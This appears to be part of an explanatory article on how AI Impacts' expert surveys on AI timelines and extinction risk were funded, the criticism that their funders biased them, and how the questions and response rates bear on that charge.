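These misses suggest that 2061 may also be too late for HLMI, since the two mathematics tasks had the latest forecast dates of the 32 tasks. But HLMI also requires machines to do every physical task better and more cheaply than people, and Levermore found in 2023 that robotics had progressed more slowly than the experts expected. The experts gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and it had not arrived by 2025, as that forecast made likely.

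## Paying for the later surveys and the dispute over funders

### Grants from 2018 to 2023

AI Impacts' documented income grew a lot after the 2016 survey, and most of it came from one funder. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy followed its small 2016 grant with $100,000 over two years, and in November 2020 it gave another $50,000. Both grants were for general support and went through MIRI.

In June 2022, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $364,893. Its *AI Impacts — General Support* again does not tie the money to a particular project.

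AI Impacts received that last grant in the month it began collecting responses for its 2022 survey, but it was expecting money for the survey from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX Future Fund (2022) had listed a grant of "up to $250k" for AI Impacts to rerun the 2016 survey and publish the results. The grant came from a programme in which the fund gave more than 100 outside people their own budgets to recommend grants. The fund's staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

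FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, three months after the last response came in. AI Impacts thanks the fund for encouraging the survey but explains that the bankruptcy prevented the fund from paying as planned. AI Impacts therefore needed another source of money for fieldwork it had already done. In their 2025 journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They don't say how much each gave or how the money was split between the two surveys. Open Philanthropy's June 2022 grant was unrestricted and probably large enough to cover the shortfall, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund may have covered it instead.

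The next survey had its own grant. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a $345,000 award for "an expert survey" in August 2023. The team started its 2023 fieldwork two months later and names Open Philanthropy as a funder, so the grant almost certainly paid for that round. The award may not match the survey's exact cost, though, because Open Philanthropy changed the amount in March 2024, after the fieldwork. It has not published the original figure or a reason for the change, which could reflect the final bills or support for the survey that AI Impacts ran later in 2024.

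Open Philanthropy also lists $620,000 from 2023 for two years of general support. Its five grants from 2018 to 2023 add up to $1,479,893, of which only the $345,000 was specifically for a survey.

### Three more surveys

A mostly academic team ran the first follow-up in 2019. Two of its members, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had worked on the 2016 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) thank a more varied group of funders than AI Impacts has had. Besides Open Philanthropy, these funders include the Minerva Research Initiative, the US Defense Department's social science programme, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future.

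| Survey | Named funders | Payment per participant | Contacted | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Minerva, CIFAR, OECD, Long-Term Future Fund | None mentioned in the paper's main text | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 2060, with an easier definition |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | No figure in AI Impacts' write-up | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2059 in the write-up, 2060 in the journal paper |
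| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50 or an equivalent donation | 20,066 | 2,778 (15% of working addresses) | 2047 |

The 2019 date is not directly comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They used the original definition only for people who had taken part in 2016. The team could match the answers of 49 of these people across the two surveys, and the group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be chance.

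The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept the 2016 definition. The forecast moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The forecast for full automation of all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but the two forecasts remained far apart.

The reward is the only cost that can be compared with 2016, and its expected value had doubled by 2023. If all 2,650 people who finished the 2023 survey had taken the $50, the rewards would have cost $132,500. In the FAQ on the survey's methods, Grace describes paying about 2,000 people, which would come to about $100,000, or 29% of the Open Philanthropy grant.

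Dividing the grant by the number of responses gives $124 per response, but this is a poor estimate of the full cost because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed and the grant may have covered other work. There is no equivalent total for 2016.

### The complaint about funders

When the team posted its 2023 results in January 2024, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then reported that some AI researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm. It noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human survival.

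The article attributes the suggestion that this movement influenced the questions to "some researchers", without naming them. The critics it does name mostly objected to the survey itself:

- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built.
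- Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.
- Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the team for leaving out conferences on AI ethics and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, came closest to making the complaint about money. Weiss-Blatt said more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI companies and regulation.

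Grace told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers take extinction seriously. Grace had also written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and described opinion within AI Impacts as "more all over the place than people think".

AI Impacts did have financial ties to Open Philanthropy, which made all its grants to the group under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". There was also personal contact. On its page about the 2022 survey, AI Impacts thanks Ajeya Cotra, one of the two people who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, and Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund. The 2025 paper also thanks Tallinn and Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. Neither list of acknowledgments explains what each person did, so they may have commented on the questions or merely encouraged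 the project.

Grace answers the complaint in AI Impacts' FAQ, published in October 2025. She argues, among other things, that the team has little reason to please anybody because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. This is only partly convincing, because the money has come largely from a small circle of funders who share a concern about AI risk, and being able to choose among them does not make the team independent of them.

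Grace also argues that much of the money pays participants to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce the same bias to please the funder. This is a good reply to the idea that the team deliberately skewed its sample, but it has little bearing on the choice of questions.

A funder can also influence a survey without asking for a particular answer, by supporting researchers who already want to ask about the things it cares about. This is probably the main way money affected these surveys. Without such funders, there might have been no large survey asking AI researchers about extinction.

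### Did the questions push people towards alarm?

The team asked more questions about risk as the survey's budget grew. In 2016 it asked about "extremely bad" outcomes as one of five possible results of HLMI. In 2022 it added two questions specifically about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and in 2023 it added a third.

Dietterich was right that the five-outcome question requires respondents to assume HLMI will exist. But the newer questions are about "future AI advances" or future advanced AI and don't require it. Their median answers were 5% or 10%, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the result.

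Other features of the wording may matter more. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general and 10% for the same outcome caused by people failing to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests that chance or the second question's more vivid description could explain the difference.

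In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of very unlikely events and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers have seen the effect only once. Both are fair points, but AI Impacts hasn't tested that format on its own participants.

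The questionnaire also gave respondents chances to disagree with people who worry about AI. A team that only wanted support for its funders' views would have had little reason to ask such questions or publish the answers. In 2023, 55% said that concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 39% chose faster than the current speed and 35% chose slower. Of 11 possible harms, the spread of false information was the one most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern, at 86%.

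The 2019 survey shared a funder with AI Impacts, yet its median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the other rounds. The survey also received money from the Defense Department, but Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers surveyed overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Did worried people answer more often?

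As in 2016, the team kept the 2023 invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress". But it included links to earlier surveys and some of the authors' names and affiliations, so recipients could have found out more.

In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and all of them got initial response rates of 8% to 9%. Grace varied other parts of the email at the same time and admits that this was not a careful experiment. Still, the response rates show no sign that MIRI's name attracted a large number of worried researchers.

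For the 2023 survey, the team compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, which supports Mitchell's suspicion about junior people. But senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

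Mitchell's point about ethics conferences is harder to check. The team added four publication venues in 2023 and found that researchers who published in them held similar views to those who published at NeurIPS and ICML, but none of the four specialises in ethics. Such conferences are small, so including them would probably have changed the overall figures very little.

Grace's best evidence is that the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People already worried about AI therefore can't be the reason for the headline number. However, this check doesn't show how many sceptics didn't take the survey, because removing worried people from the sample doesn't add the missing sceptics.

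Some people clearly did leave after seeing the questions, since 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of people giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. It is very unlikely that they would all have answered this way, because people leave surveys for many reasons and only the third page of questions mentioned extinction. But the example shows that the exact median is less secure than the broader finding that a large share of researchers take the risk seriously.

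The FAQ's argument about people dropping out is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. The 2022 respondents were also more pessimistic, with 48% giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% in 2023. Sceptics may have dropped out more often in 2022, or opinions may have changed by 2023.

In 2024 the team gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Of the tens of thousands invited, only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research. One concern was that the results would help people campaigning to slow AI down.

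### How the team presented the results

AI Impacts' first write-up of the 2022 survey left out the forecast for full automation, which was more than a century later than the one for HLMI. The authors warned that their HLMI date was therefore probably too early as an overall estimate, but they hadn't added the full automation forecast when they last updated the page in May 2023. By then *The New York Times* and *The Economist* had cited the survey.

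They also wrote that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The number of years remaining did fall from 45 to 37, but six of those eight years had already passed, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier.

Both choices made advanced AI seem closer, but they could equally have resulted from a small team publishing quickly. The later paper fixed the larger problem by giving both forecasts in its abstract. It also reported that extreme pessimism had fallen since 2022, and its anonymised data were published so that others could check the analysis.

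The survey questions do not fully support the headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. Respondents answered questions about extinction *or* severe disempowerment, or about "extremely bad" outcomes with extinction as an example. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that calling all of this "risk of extinction" can be misleading, and that some respondents wrote about other dangers.

### Where things stood in 2025 and 2026

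The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys in October 2025, 21 months after the preprint. In the FAQ that month, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since.

It is hard to tell how much money AI Impacts has now. The two-year grant from 2023 should have run out in about 2025, and Open Philanthropy lists no later one. AI Impacts still names Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors as supporters, but the same page includes an appeal for money to get through 2023, so it is probably out of date. AI Impacts also says that new work on the project takes place at MIRI.

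Other groups now ask similar questions more often. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, launched a monthly panel in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see when individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts can rarely do.

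In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are close to AI Impacts' date of 2047, but the institute's definition covers only non-physical work and is easier to meet, so its experts were arguably more cautious.

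In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch announcement, a reader objected that the institute had reported one result as a plain probability. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The institute corrected its report.

The panel's 2026 results list no funder. But Open Philanthropy has been a major supporter of the institute, so anyone who distrusts AI Impacts' surveys because of their funding would have similar grounds to distrust this panel.
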